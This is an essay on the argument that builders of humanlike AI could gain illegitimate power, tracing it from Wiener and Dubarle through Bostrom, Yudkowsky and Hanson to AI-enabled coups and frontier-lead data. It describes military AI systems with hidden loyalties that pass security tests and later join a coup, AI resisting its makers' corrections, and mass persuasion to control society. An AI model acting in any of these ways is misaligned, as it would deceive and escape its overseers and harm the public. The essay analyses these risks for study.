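# Power and moral burden in the control of humanlike AI: the early argument and its critics

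## What does the argument say, and where did it begin?

Since the late 1940s, a small number of mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have warned that a machine with humanlike general intelligence would give whoever built or controlled it enormous power, and a responsibility that no small group should carry. Such a machine is now usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a human can. The warning began before that term existed, when there were almost no computers. Unlike the more familiar warning about machines turning against humanity, it concerns the danger from people, particularly the builders, meaning the people and organisations that design, fund and direct an advanced AI system, as distinct from those who only use it.

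The early writers gave the argument in pieces. The pieces fit together as five premises:

1. People can build AGI.
2. An AGI can do, or direct, most of the work that now needs many people.
3. One group may have AGI first, or may control most of it.
4. That group can then impose its will on everyone else.
5. No small group has a right to that position, and nobody can safely trust a small group with it.

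If all five hold, the builders should not end up with sole control of the technology, however good their intentions. The argument led to two main proposals for avoiding that outcome: building the AI to serve everyone's considered wishes, and spreading the technology widely.

The premise about work accounts for much of what sets AGI apart from earlier inventions. Rulers, generals and company owners have always depended on many other people, who can strike, desert, leak information or work slowly. A group whose machines did the work of its clerks, engineers and analysts would depend much less on people. The premise about who reaches AGI first concerns only what *may* happen, so the conclusion is about a risk and is not a forecast. Someone who expects a dozen rival groups to reach AGI in the same year can accept nearly all the other premises and still not worry much.

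The moral premise claims both that the people in control are unfit for that position and that they have no right to it. These claims are independent. A wise and kind group might still have no right to rule, and an elected government might have some right to the position but be quite unfit for it. A critic who shows only that the people in charge are decent, for example, has not answered the claim that they have no right to rule.

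### Some terms

Several of the definitions in this field come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the ablest people at almost everything, and he counted scientific invention, wisdom and skill in dealing with others among the things it must be better at. The definition excludes Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which was good at one thing. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community. They achieve things no individual could, but Bostrom thought them too loosely integrated to count as intellects, and worse than single humans at many tasks. (His example was that nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community.)

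The five premises need AGI but do not strictly need superintelligence, partly because AI can be copied. As Bostrom noted, an artificial mind is software, so once the first one exists, each further copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it. A group with one human-level program and a very large stock of chips therefore has a workforce. Superintelligence would make that group's position far stronger, which is why writers care about the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one years to decades. In 2003 Bostrom suspected that it might take days rather than years, because reaching human level seemed to him much harder than going on from there.

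"Singleton", another of Bostrom's terms, means a world order with one highest decision-making agency. The agency could be a tyranny, a democracy or an AI, so the term doesn't imply that the arrangement is good or bad. A group that used AGI to impose its will on everyone would create a singleton, but a world federation whose voters could dismiss its government would also be one.

Bostrom also distinguishes the control problem, which is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to ensure that the people AI empowers use it for the common good. He described both in the 2003 paper, before he named them. In one case, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in the goal system and gets a machine whose goal is to manufacture paperclips. In the other, creators deliberately build a superintelligence to serve themselves. If a laboratory builds an AI that does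 exactly what its directors want, it has solved the control problem. But if the directors want to run the country, the political problem remains and is arguably worse than before, since an obedient machine is more useful to a would-be ruler than an erratic one.

"Spreading control" needs more care than any of these terms, because people use it to mean at least four different things. It can mean possession of models, as when a shopkeeper downloads an open-weights model onto their own computer and nobody can take it back. The developer of such a model has released its trained numerical parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. Spreading control can also mean access, as when a student pays a monthly fee for a chatbot that runs on a company's machines, and the company can raise the price, refuse a request or close the account. It can mean a share in the profits, as when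 a retiree's pension fund owns stock in an AI company. Or it can mean a say in decisions, as when a parent votes in a school-board election where the candidates disagree about AI tutors.

A company could give a billion people access to AI and keep every important decision to itself. A government could keep the only copy of a powerful model and still answer to voters for how it was used. A bus driver may benefit greatly from AI without anyone asking his opinion of it. So a proposal to "democratise" the technology means little until we know which of the four it would widen, and proposals over the decades have differed greatly on this.

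### Wiener in 1947

The first parts of the argument came from cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines. The field was named by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. During the Second World War he worked on the mathematics of predicting an aircraft's path for anti-aircraft fire, and he later refused all military work. In *Cybernetics*, whose introduction he dated November 1947, he proposed that the new high-speed computer could serve as the central nervous system of an automatic factory, with artificial sense organs supplying its input and motors acting on its output. He thought such factories could be built as soon as people were willing to put as much into them as they had put into radar.

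Wiener then asked what this would do to people who live by selling their work. He argued that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, because no labourer could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The new one would devalue the human brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as skilled carpenters had survived the first, but the average person would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. Wiener was concerned enough to approach the American labour movement. One or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large union federation, gave him an intelligent hearing, but nothing came of it. By their own account as well as his, the union officials had trained for disputes over wages and conditions and were unprepared for a question of this size.

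Wiener thought that he and his colleagues had helped to start something with great possibilities for good and evil, and that they could only hand it over to the world as it was, which he called the world of Belsen and Hiroshima. Suppressing the work would leave it to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. The best they could do was to make sure that a large public understood it, and to keep their own research as far as possible from war and exploitation. Some of his colleagues hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh what cybernetics was adding to the concentration of power. Wiener called this "a very slight hope", because he believed that power always gathers "in the hands of the most unscrupulous".

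So by 1947 Wiener had described the economic mechanism and distrusted whoever ends up on top. But he gave no argument for his strong claim about the unscrupulous. If it is true, choosing trustworthy builders will not help for long, and if it is only a tendency, the case against concentration depends on how likely the unscrupulous are to gain power. He was also thinking of machines for routine decisions, well short of AGI, and did not consider one group pulling ahead of all the others.

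### Dubarle's governing machine

That picture came from a review of *Cybernetics* by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and theologian with a strong interest in logic. The book appeared in Paris and the United States on 22 October 1948, and *Le Monde* printed the review on 28 December under the title "Vers la machine à gouverner" ("Towards the governing machine"). In *La machine à gouverner*, a study of the article, Triclot (2010) counts it among the very first reactions to the book in the general press; *Time* had covered the book one day earlier. Triclot also points out that when Dubarle wrote, there were hardly any computers in the modern sense anywhere, and certainly none in France.

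*Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group that campaigns against technological domination, reprints the full French text. Dubarle began by observing that the new machines all gathered data, worked methodically on a set problem and delivered either knowledge or a decision, faster and more completely than an unaided person. His examples, which existed or soon might, were a reading device for the blind, the predictor for anti-aircraft guns, a machine to run a postal cheque office and a chess-playing machine. He then turned to government, where a machine might collect information on production and markets, take account of average human psychology and the measures open to the authorities, and work out how the situation would most probably develop. In principle, such a machine could cover the whole system of political decisions, whether for many states or for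 a single world government.

Dubarle then used game theory, John von Neumann's mathematics of strategy, in which each player chooses the best policy on the assumption that the others are doing the same. He treated human affairs as a game with many players and incomplete rules. A state with the governing machine would be the shrewdest player in every field and the only one co-ordinating all the rest. It could make any other player choose between almost immediate ruin and co-operation with the plan, without outside violence, merely by playing the game. This is a fairly complete version of the claim that one party could impose its will on everyone else. It is unusual because the state would do so through better prediction, without needing an army.

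Dubarle did not think the governing machine was close. The volume of information was one obstacle, but a worse one was that people react to each turn of the game and so change its rules while it is under way. The Gallup organisation, for example, had just failed to foresee President Truman's re-election. As far as he could judge, only two conditions could make prediction stable. Either the mass of players would have to remain unaware of what was happening, while informed players exploited their ignorance and perhaps arranged to prolong it, or the players would have to show enough goodwill to leave their decisions to one or a few leaders with arbitrary privileges. Both conditions put a few people in charge, so on this account the machine needs an unequal society in order to work, as well as producing one. Dubarle feared a world state in which deliberate injustice was the only possible condition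 for the "statistical happiness" of the masses. He suggested that the cybernetics teams recruit some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

English readers know Dubarle's article mainly through Wiener (1950), who translated a long stretch of it, not always closely, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Dubarle's "gouvernement unique", a single government of the planet, became a "human government". Measures that authorities might take became quantities that someone might measure, and the informed players who exploit the ignorance of the mass became one skilled player. The first change matters most for the history of the argument, because a single government of the planet amounts to a singleton, and that idea appears clearly in the English only near the end, in the phrase "World State".

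Dubarle's 1948 newspaper speculation carries little weight as a forecast. Triclot traces the image partly to how French engineers then thought about computing. Louis Couffignal, the country's leading designer, modelled his machine on the division of labour in a calculating office, and his project failed in 1952. On this reading, Dubarle applied the office model to a whole state. He also soon retreated, writing in the journal *Esprit* in September 1950 that the resources for an effective scientific government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. He left the political alarm to the journal's editor, Albert Béguin. His retreat concerned feasibility and timing, which do not affect the conditional claim that a player who can out-predict everyone can also dictate to everyone.

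### Wiener's reply

Wiener printed Dubarle's warning but placed the danger in the people who might use the governing machine, rather than in the machine itself. He answered that the machine was far too crude to rule humanity by itself, with less than a thousandth of the purposive independence of a human being. But a single person or "a block of human beings" might use such machines, helpless on their own, to gain more control over everyone else. He added that, even without a machine, political leaders might manage their populations with techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if someone had designed them mechanically.

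These words come from the second edition, published in 1954. The chapter mentions developments of the 1950s, so Wiener must have revised parts of it. Steve Heims, who introduced the 1989 reprint, compared the two editions and found the first blunter and more political. In 1950 Wiener said he wanted to warn against "a purely selfish exploitation" of the new machines and to protest against organisations in which all orders come from above and none return. The 1954 preface emphasised the physics of probability instead. Heims thought it unsurprising that a publisher at the height of the McCarthy period would prefer a focus other than the misuse of technology for profit. Despite the change of emphasis, the second edition kept the reply to Dubarle.

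Wiener also claimed that a kind of governing machine was already at work on both sides of the Cold War. He meant game-theoretic techniques used by a "machine-like group of men", not a single device that made policy. In his account, armies, corporations and government bureaus were machines whose parts were flesh and blood. This makes the argument broader but less clear, because if a large organisation is already a machine for concentrating power, it is not obvious what computers add. The premise about work supplies an answer, since an organisation made of people still needs their cooperation, but Wiener did not draw this contrast with computers himself.

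His reassurance about autonomous machines was, by his own account, temporary. It depended on a weakness "that saves us so far", which was that the machine could not yet take in the vast range of probability in human situations. As machines lose that weakness, the reassurance no longer holds, but his warning about their owners still does. He partly saw this. A few pages later he compared a machine that can learn to the djinnee in the bottle, and wrote that it would be in no way obliged to make the decisions its makers would have made or would accept. Anyone who left the choice to such a machine would find the responsibility coming back to him. A single chapter from 1954 therefore describes both of Bostrom's problems, though it doesn't name them.

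### Turing's different expectation

Wiener had met Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, during a three-week visit to England in the spring of 1947, and they discussed cybernetics at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington. Turing reached a different conclusion about where the power would go. He gave his view in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. The programme's regular panel included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

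Turing supposed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible and asked what would follow from building them. He expected resistance from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He observed that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". He cited Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, a Victorian satire about a country where people have destroyed their machines because they feared the machines would take control.

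Wiener cited the same novel to nearly the opposite effect. He took from Butler the image of machines that cannot act for themselves but conquer mankind by using men as their subordinate organs, and he advised readers to treat it more as a figure of speech than as science. In his own version, someone behind the machine always gains from it, while Turing's version mentions no owner. If the machines stay obedient, the character of the builders and the number of people who share in their decisions are nearly all that matters, but if control passes to the machines whoever builds them, those things matter only while the builders can still decide anything. The two versions differ on whether a machine that can outthink its owner goes on doing what the owner wants, which neither man had any means of testing.

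### From automation to AGI

For some decades the worry about owners was mostly about automation and record-keeping. In *God and Golem, Inc*, whose preface is dated August 1963, Wiener wrote that unemployment from automation was no longer a conjecture. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the French school for senior civil servants, returned to Dubarle's phrase in an October 1980 essay in *Le Monde*, which Pièces et main d'œuvre reprint beside the 1948 review. Kalfon counted 120,000 automated files on people and things in France, with the average citizen appearing in about two hundred of them. He wrote that governing machines made their holders more effective without making them any more thoughtful or wise. This is the argument's moral premise, although Kalfon was writing about databases.

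The argument took its present form in the 2000s, when a few writers applied it to machines that could match or exceed people at everything. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, began publishing on superintelligent machines in 2001. He added the idea that the builders of such machines act on humanity's behalf and are accountable to it, and he later proposed open-source design as a safeguard.

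Bostrom made the strongest version of the claim about imposing a will in 2003, when he wrote that the first superintelligence might well be unrivalled, able to bring about almost any outcome and to thwart any attempt to stop it. One risk "that must be guarded against" was that its developers would give it the goal of serving only a small group, such as themselves or whoever had commissioned it. He thought that at least all humans should receive a significant share of the benefits, and that if the benefits were vast enough, their exact division would matter less than making sure nobody went without. In terms of the four senses set out above, he proposed sharing the benefits but said little here about who would decide. His premises can evidently support haste as well as restraint, because he concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence with great care and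 as soon as possible. He expected someone to build it sooner or later if it was feasible, and he thought it could help against other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation in California, proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Shane Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, measured intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that measure, a superintelligent machine can get almost anything done almost anywhere, so Legg wrote that it would come close to absolute power. Two years later he co-founded DeepMind, a company set up to build AGI.

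## Why would a lead in AI become power over everyone else?

Legg's remark about absolute power concerned what a superintelligent machine could do. It doesn't explain how one group would get far enough ahead to be the only one with such a machine, or why everyone else would have to accept this. Writers since the 1960s have suggested several mechanisms. AI might improve AI, so that a small lead soon becomes a large one. It might earn money that pays for better AI, which would also help a group outgrow its rivals. It might also replace the soldiers, officials and employees on whom rulers and owners depend, which could matter even where no group is far ahead.

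### AI that improves AI

The statistician I. J. Good published the classic argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

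How fast this would go depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes a year. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and capability would hit some physical limit within two years. If every doubling takes a year, growth is ordinary exponential growth. If the easy improvements run out faster than the AI gets better at finding new ones, each doubling takes longer than the last, and there is no explosion even though AI is doing all the research.

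In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. He thought several groups would probably go through takeoff together if it lasted decades, but that the leader might finish before the next group had started if it took a week. The speed of takeoff therefore affects who holds power, as well as how much time there is to correct mistakes.

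In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on a blog and argued that an AI takeoff would be fast. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. One of the last, *What I Think, If Not Why*, lists Yudkowsky's positions without arguing for them. He expected an AI to reach a point where it could keep improving itself, after which its abilities would rise until they neared the limits of its hardware. He did not insist that this would take a week, and thought his argument would hold equally well if it took two years.

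Hanson objected in a comment that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. The reply was that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was hardly unheard of. The objection matters because a lead becomes a decisive advantage only if rivals fail to respond in time. They might copy the work, steal it, threaten its owner or send soldiers.

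### What a few months' lead is worth

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every T months, and a rival follows the same path L months behind. The rival now has the capability the leader had L months ago. Since then, the leader's capability has doubled L/T times, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T).

| Rival's lag (L) | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
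|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |

When AI progress speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. Suppose a rival is four months behind and capability doubles every four months, so the leader is twice as capable. The leader's AI then starts to speed up research, cutting the doubling time to one month, and the rival makes the same change four months later. By then the leader's capability has doubled four times, while the rival has only just reached the level the leader had when its research sped up. The leader is now sixteen times as capable as the rival, though the lag is still four months.

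The formula holds only if both groups improve exponentially, at the same rate and with a constant lag, and these conditions may not hold. A rival who copies the leader's methods reduces the lag, L. If the doubling time falls to one month but leaks also cut the lag to one month, the leader's advantage is back to a factor of 2. A rival who cannot get enough chips may fall behind faster than the formula implies. The quantity that doubles must also be one we can sensibly measure in multiples. The amount of research a system completes in a day might qualify, but most test scores don't, because a student with 80 marks does not know twice as much as one with 40.

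Even if one side really were sixteen times as capable, its lead in power could be smaller or larger than that, depending on what the two sides were competing for. An air force with sixteen times as much engineering effort does not get sixteen times as many aircraft if it is short of factories and fuel. A country with a few nuclear weapons can deter one that is far stronger in every other way. In other contests a tiny margin is enough, as when the fastest trading program gets nearly every profitable trade. Hanson included "quality sensitivity", meaning how much success depends on quality, among the factors that determine how unequal a race will be.

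### Money that buys intelligence

In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) thought a fast takeoff was unlikely but still expected power to concentrate in a few institutions, because only they had the computing resources that the first human-level AI would need. The winner of the race would already be using those resources fairly efficiently, which would leave little room for a sudden jump. The AI would also need knowledge, which it would have to get by interacting with the world.

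Hibbard also argued from biology. Across mammals whose brains differ ten-thousandfold in volume, the diameter of the network of neurons stays at about 2.6, while the number of connections per neuron rises with brain size. If AI works the same way, explosive growth may be hard, because a bigger artificial brain would need more connections per neuron as well as more neurons. Hibbard acknowledged that this similarity between AI and biological brains is a large assumption.

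Hibbard concluded that we, and especially our children, would probably live in a world shaped by a few large AIs. He disagreed with people who inferred that a slow takeoff would produce many AIs of roughly equal power, because early systems would benefit from a loop in which intelligence earns money and money buys more intelligence. A company with slightly better AI wins more customers, spends the profits on chips and researchers, and has even better AI the following year. Late and weak entrants fall further behind.

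Eight months later, Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, described the same loop in terms of brains. People naturally have roughly the same intelligence, but artificial brains could vary as much as buildings and ships vary in size. Once people's wealth depended on their intelligence, and their intelligence on the brain they could afford, there would be a few very intelligent brains and many less intelligent ones, including every human brain. Ordinary people would not understand the languages the most intelligent brains used, so they would have no part in the most important policy discussions.

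Hibbard's loop widens a lead only if the company with more intelligence earns a higher rate of return, which he asserted but did not show. Imagine one company with $100 billion to invest and another with $50 billion, both reinvesting their profits. If both earn 50 per cent a year, the larger stays twice the size of the smaller. If better AI lets the larger company earn 60 per cent while the smaller earns 40, it will be nearly four times the size after five years. Competition can work against the leader by passing the gains on to customers through lower prices, and investors are often willing to fund the company in second place.

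Hibbard thought wealth would become power over other people through persuasion. Many internet services are free because advertisers and political campaigns pay for them. An AI that talks with millions of people could slip persuasion into ordinary conversation and create subtle peer pressure, which he thought would eventually allow it to control society. Like the rule of Dubarle's governing machine, this control would not require an army. Hibbard feared this outcome most because it followed so naturally from the existing business.

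### People who can refuse

In March 1920 troops backing Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing German official, occupied Berlin and drove out the elected government. Civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and a general strike cut off the city's transport, power and water. He gave up after four days because he could not run the country without the people who worked in it.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies, so that a very small group or even one person could carry out a coup. A head of government or a military commander could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The people running an AI project could build secret loyalties into AI systems, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few senior people in a company or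 a government might have sole access to AI with superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain strength until they could stage a coup.

If Kapp had controlled systems of this kind, they could have drafted his decrees, paid his troops, and run the trains and power stations while the human staff were on strike. But if the systems in the ministries had followed the constitution, they would have blocked him just as the officials did, and he could not have bribed or frightened them. AI removes the human check only if the systems obey whoever wants it removed. The danger therefore depends partly on who writes the systems' instructions and whether anyone else can inspect those instructions. It also depends on the systems obeying anyone at all, and getting them to do so is the control problem.

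This mechanism doesn't require much of a lead. A government with the world's third-best AI could still dispense with its own citizens' labour, provided that AI could do nearly all the work, including physical work. Until then, people still in essential jobs keep their leverage. Yudkowsky made a similar point about factories in a comment to Hanson. Automating one step among many brings only a marginal gain, because the owner can't run at full speed or close the personnel department until all the humans have gone. If states work the same way, people might keep most of their power to refuse until quite late and then lose it quickly.

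Hanson replied that a highly automated producer might still buy many of its inputs from other groups, with each specialising and trading with the rest. An owner without employees would then still need suppliers, who could also refuse to cooperate. This would limit the owner's power, but refusal by a dozen companies is a much narrower check than refusal by millions of workers.

### Hanson's objection: innovations leak

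Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. The company keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson then offered the closest real case he knew. Douglas Engelbart, an American computing pioneer, proposed in 1962 that people use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about a great deal, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The team had never become radically more productive than other people, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands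 of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson's general objection was that innovations leak, that people trade them, and that they come from many sources. Competitors who can see what the leader is doing will copy the best of it, and shared standards make copying easier. When companies buy parts from one another, some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers. Hanson thought that farming and industry had brought much less inequality between competitors than some earlier transitions, such as the origin of life, where one form seems to have eliminated every trace of the others. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily. In an older essay, "Dreams of Autarky", he suggested that futurists imagine self-sufficient groups because humans evolved in small tribes and have not got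 used to how much they now depend on strangers.

By the end of the debate, Hanson had traced the disagreement to how AI improves. If it improves mainly by accumulating content, meaning a large amount of learned detail that many developers can share, the whole AI industry might grow very fast without any single project getting far ahead. To get far ahead, a project would need a series of deep insights into architecture, the basic design of the system. Hanson noted that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would together multiply it by about a million. He still thought this was nowhere near enough to take over the world, and he saw no evidence that such insights come close together.

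"Total Tech Wars", Hanson's best-known post in the exchange, makes a different objection, that people can describe any new technology as a war because it creates winners and losers. A total war exists as soon as a substantial group believes in it, since members of that group will refuse to share and others may have to do the same. In terms of the formula, fear of a winner-take-all race can itself lengthen the lag between competitors. Hanson wanted companies to seek profits for their shareholders and let themselves become interdependent, expecting other companies to do the same.

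### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the next day with "Singletons Rule OK", which deals mainly with the charge about war. He wrote that calling a technology winner-take-all is a claim about the technology, not a moral stance. A group might be able to become a singleton and choose not to, or become one and harm nobody. He also found a future without a singleton abhorrent, because many powers able to attack one another would devote enormous resources to defence, and nobody could prevent atrocities inside another power's territory.

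That does not answer the point about leaks. Yudkowsky's answer is scattered through other posts and a comment under "Total Tech Wars", where he described possible "tech landscapes". On a smooth one, nobody dominates even if nobody shares. On a somewhat steep one, the leader's gains compound and it pulls away unless participants trade their advances. But if there are cliffs, a group that had shared everything up to today could make one more discovery tomorrow and be able to take over anyway. He accepted that Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy could occur on the somewhat steep landscape, where he placed nanotechnology, but he thought AI belonged on the one with cliffs.

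One of his reasons was that AI systems could not easily trade what they had learned. In 2008 nobody bought learned content to plug into a new AI, because it was easier to learn everything again from raw examples. Even two programs with identical code, shown the same apple, would form concepts that neither could read in the other. Improvements would therefore tend to stay with whoever made them.

He also argued that a short lag offers little protection if progress is fast enough. He imagined teams racing to make working software copies of human researchers that run at ten thousand times human speed. A team that finished one day early would gain about 27 years of thinking time. It could publish its methods and let everyone join, but only if it trusted every partner not to keep some technique secret.

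The AI systems of the 2020s partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. The leading ones are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing, and several companies have built them in similar ways. This fits Hanson's emphasis on content and common methods better than Yudkowsky's picture of designs too different to share anything. But Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, and much of the progress since has come from something close to that. Yudkowsky also expected that an AI able to do one difficult human job could learn many others, and general-purpose models support this so far. None of this tests whether there is a cliff, because no AI has yet taken over its own development.

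### Who has been in front?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the index for about a year. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. If we treat seven weeks as the lag in the formula, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.3 when capability doubles every four months, and by about 3 when it doubles every month.

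This is fairly strong evidence that no project has been steadily pulling away. But it counts changes of model, and the new top model often comes from the company that was already leading. In Epoch AI's scores from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top model changed six times but the top company changed only twice. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November and lost it about three weeks later, and OpenAI held it the rest of the time. In June ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had put Anthropic in front by one point, for the first time in over a year. Epoch AI's table has GPT-5.5 Pro very slightly ahead, at 161.3 to 161.0, but the uncertainty range for each is about 158 to 170, so the gap is little evidence that either model is better.

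The index also gives little evidence about a lead that a company keeps to itself. UberTool would not have sold its best tools, and if a laboratory did the same, its public systems could keep trading places with its rivals' while its internal systems pulled ahead.

A better sign of that would be the share of a laboratory's AI research that its own AI carries out. Only the laboratories are well placed to measure this, so outsiders would largely have to rely on what they report. In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that goal doesn't show how much of the work AI does now.

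As a rough calculation, suppose AI did a quarter of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before. A doubling that used to take four months would then take three. To cut it to one month, AI would have to do three quarters of the research instantly. The true effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, if AI also speeds up the work that people lead. Epoch's index is only weak evidence either way. Its best score rose by about 14 points between April 2025 and April 2026, with about 11 of those points coming after early October. That might reflect faster research or just the timing of releases.

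### One project or a few firms?

The turnover at the top counts against rule by a single project, but it is compatible with rule by a few firms, which Hibbard expected. Whoever controls a project that is far ahead can set terms for the rest of the world. If three or four firms are about equally advanced, a customer or a government can switch between them, an unhappy engineer can leave for a competitor, and each firm has a reason to expose the others' misconduct. The firms may still agree where their interests coincide, such as on prices or on the rules they would like governments to adopt, and people outside the firms would have no vote on what they do.

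The few firms are also concentrated in the United States. Epoch AI found that developers there have built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. More recent scores show a similar gap. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max reached 153.2 in May 2026, about the same score Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier.

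A single government could therefore turn several rivals into one project. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate and is quoted in Hanson's "Total Tech Wars", thought any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would probably nationalise a company on the verge of such a breakthrough. If the US government did this to all the leading laboratories, the relevant lag would be the seven months to the nearest foreign competitor rather than the seven weeks between leading models. With capability doubling every month, that would raise the leader's advantage from a factor of about 3 to 128.

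## Would the builders hold the power, or would the machine?

A group that pulls far ahead in AI gains power over everyone else only if its AI does what the group wants. Some of the people most worried about superintelligence think it probably would not. In their view, the argument about builders rests on the doubtful assumption that somebody can steer such a machine. If nobody can, the builders lose their power along with everyone else, much as Turing expected in 1951. This objection challenges the premise that the leading group could impose its will. It does not challenge the moral premise, since a group that could not rule might still have no right to.

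### The question about terrorists

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) separated the problem of choosing something good for a superintelligence to do from that of giving it any goal at all without wiping out humanity, which he called the hard part. An AI trained to make humans smile, for example, might acquire a goal that it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Designers who have not solved the second problem get a result like this whatever they intend, so he called their intentions "irrelevant to the outcome".

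People occasionally asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He answered that it would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. The terrorists would have failed in the same way as anyone else, and they would die along with their enemies. He wrote that he would worry about them once he had finished worrying about brilliant, well-intentioned university researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital. The outcome would be the same, and academics and companies were far more likely to build an AI first. He thought the question mostly gave people an excuse to go back to arguing about politics.

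His guess about who would get there first has held up well, since companies build all the leading models. His claim that the outcome would be the same is much harder to check. It depends on the hard part still being unsolved when somebody builds a superintelligence, and in 2004 he could support it only with imagined examples.

### Who would "use" a superintelligence?

In December 2015 the founders of OpenAI announced that they would make their AI freely available so that no single party would control the technology. A journalist asked whether this would help a Dr. Evil. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *Should AI Be Open?*, on Slate Star Codex, that both sides kept discussing who would "use" a superintelligence, as if it were a microwave. He wrote that we should cry tears of joy if Dr. Evil managed to use one, because anyone having usable control over the first superintelligence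 would be "so much more than we have any right to expect".

Alexander's main reason was that computers do what people tell them, which is often not what people meant. Google Maps has a fairly simple task and tens of millions of people test it every day, but it has still suggested driving off a cliff. When that happens, Google patches the program. An AI more powerful than its makers might fully understand that they had made a mistake and still resist the patch. Alexander compared this to aliens who land, explain that they created us and meant us to eat our children, and ask us to line up to be corrected. He also thought that if AI went quickly from the level of a cow to far above the human level, we would learn little from testing the early version about the later one, which would have many more ways to cause trouble.

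Alexander thought it would matter who controlled AI in two cases. The first was if AI passed slowly through the human level, when he expected many systems of roughly equal ability, which people could adjust until the systems cooperated. The second was if AI became stronger than an army very quickly but stayed well behaved, in which case, he wrote, we really would have to worry about Dr. Evil.

### When ownership matters most

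The main danger depends on whether anyone can control the AI and on how many groups have it.

| | One group has the AI | Many groups or people have it |
|---|---|---|
| Its holders can control it | The group rules everyone else, and nobody can remove it | Some holders use it to harm others, or fight among themselves |
| Nobody can control it | The AI pursues a goal nobody chose, and its owners lose along with everyone else | The same, with more chances for it to happen |

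Who owns the AI matters more than whether it is safe only if control is likely. To see how likely control has to be, suppose a good future is worth 100 points, extinction 0, and permanent rule by the AI's owners 50. Suppose also that people who can control the AI are equally likely to use it well or to rule through it. A future in which somebody controls the AI is then worth 75 points on average. We can compare two imaginary reforms, one guaranteeing that whoever controls the AI uses it well and the other guaranteeing that somebody controls it.

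| Chance that somebody can control the AI | Expected value with no reform | Gain from guaranteeing good use | Gain from guaranteeing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 67.5 |
| 90% | 67.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 |

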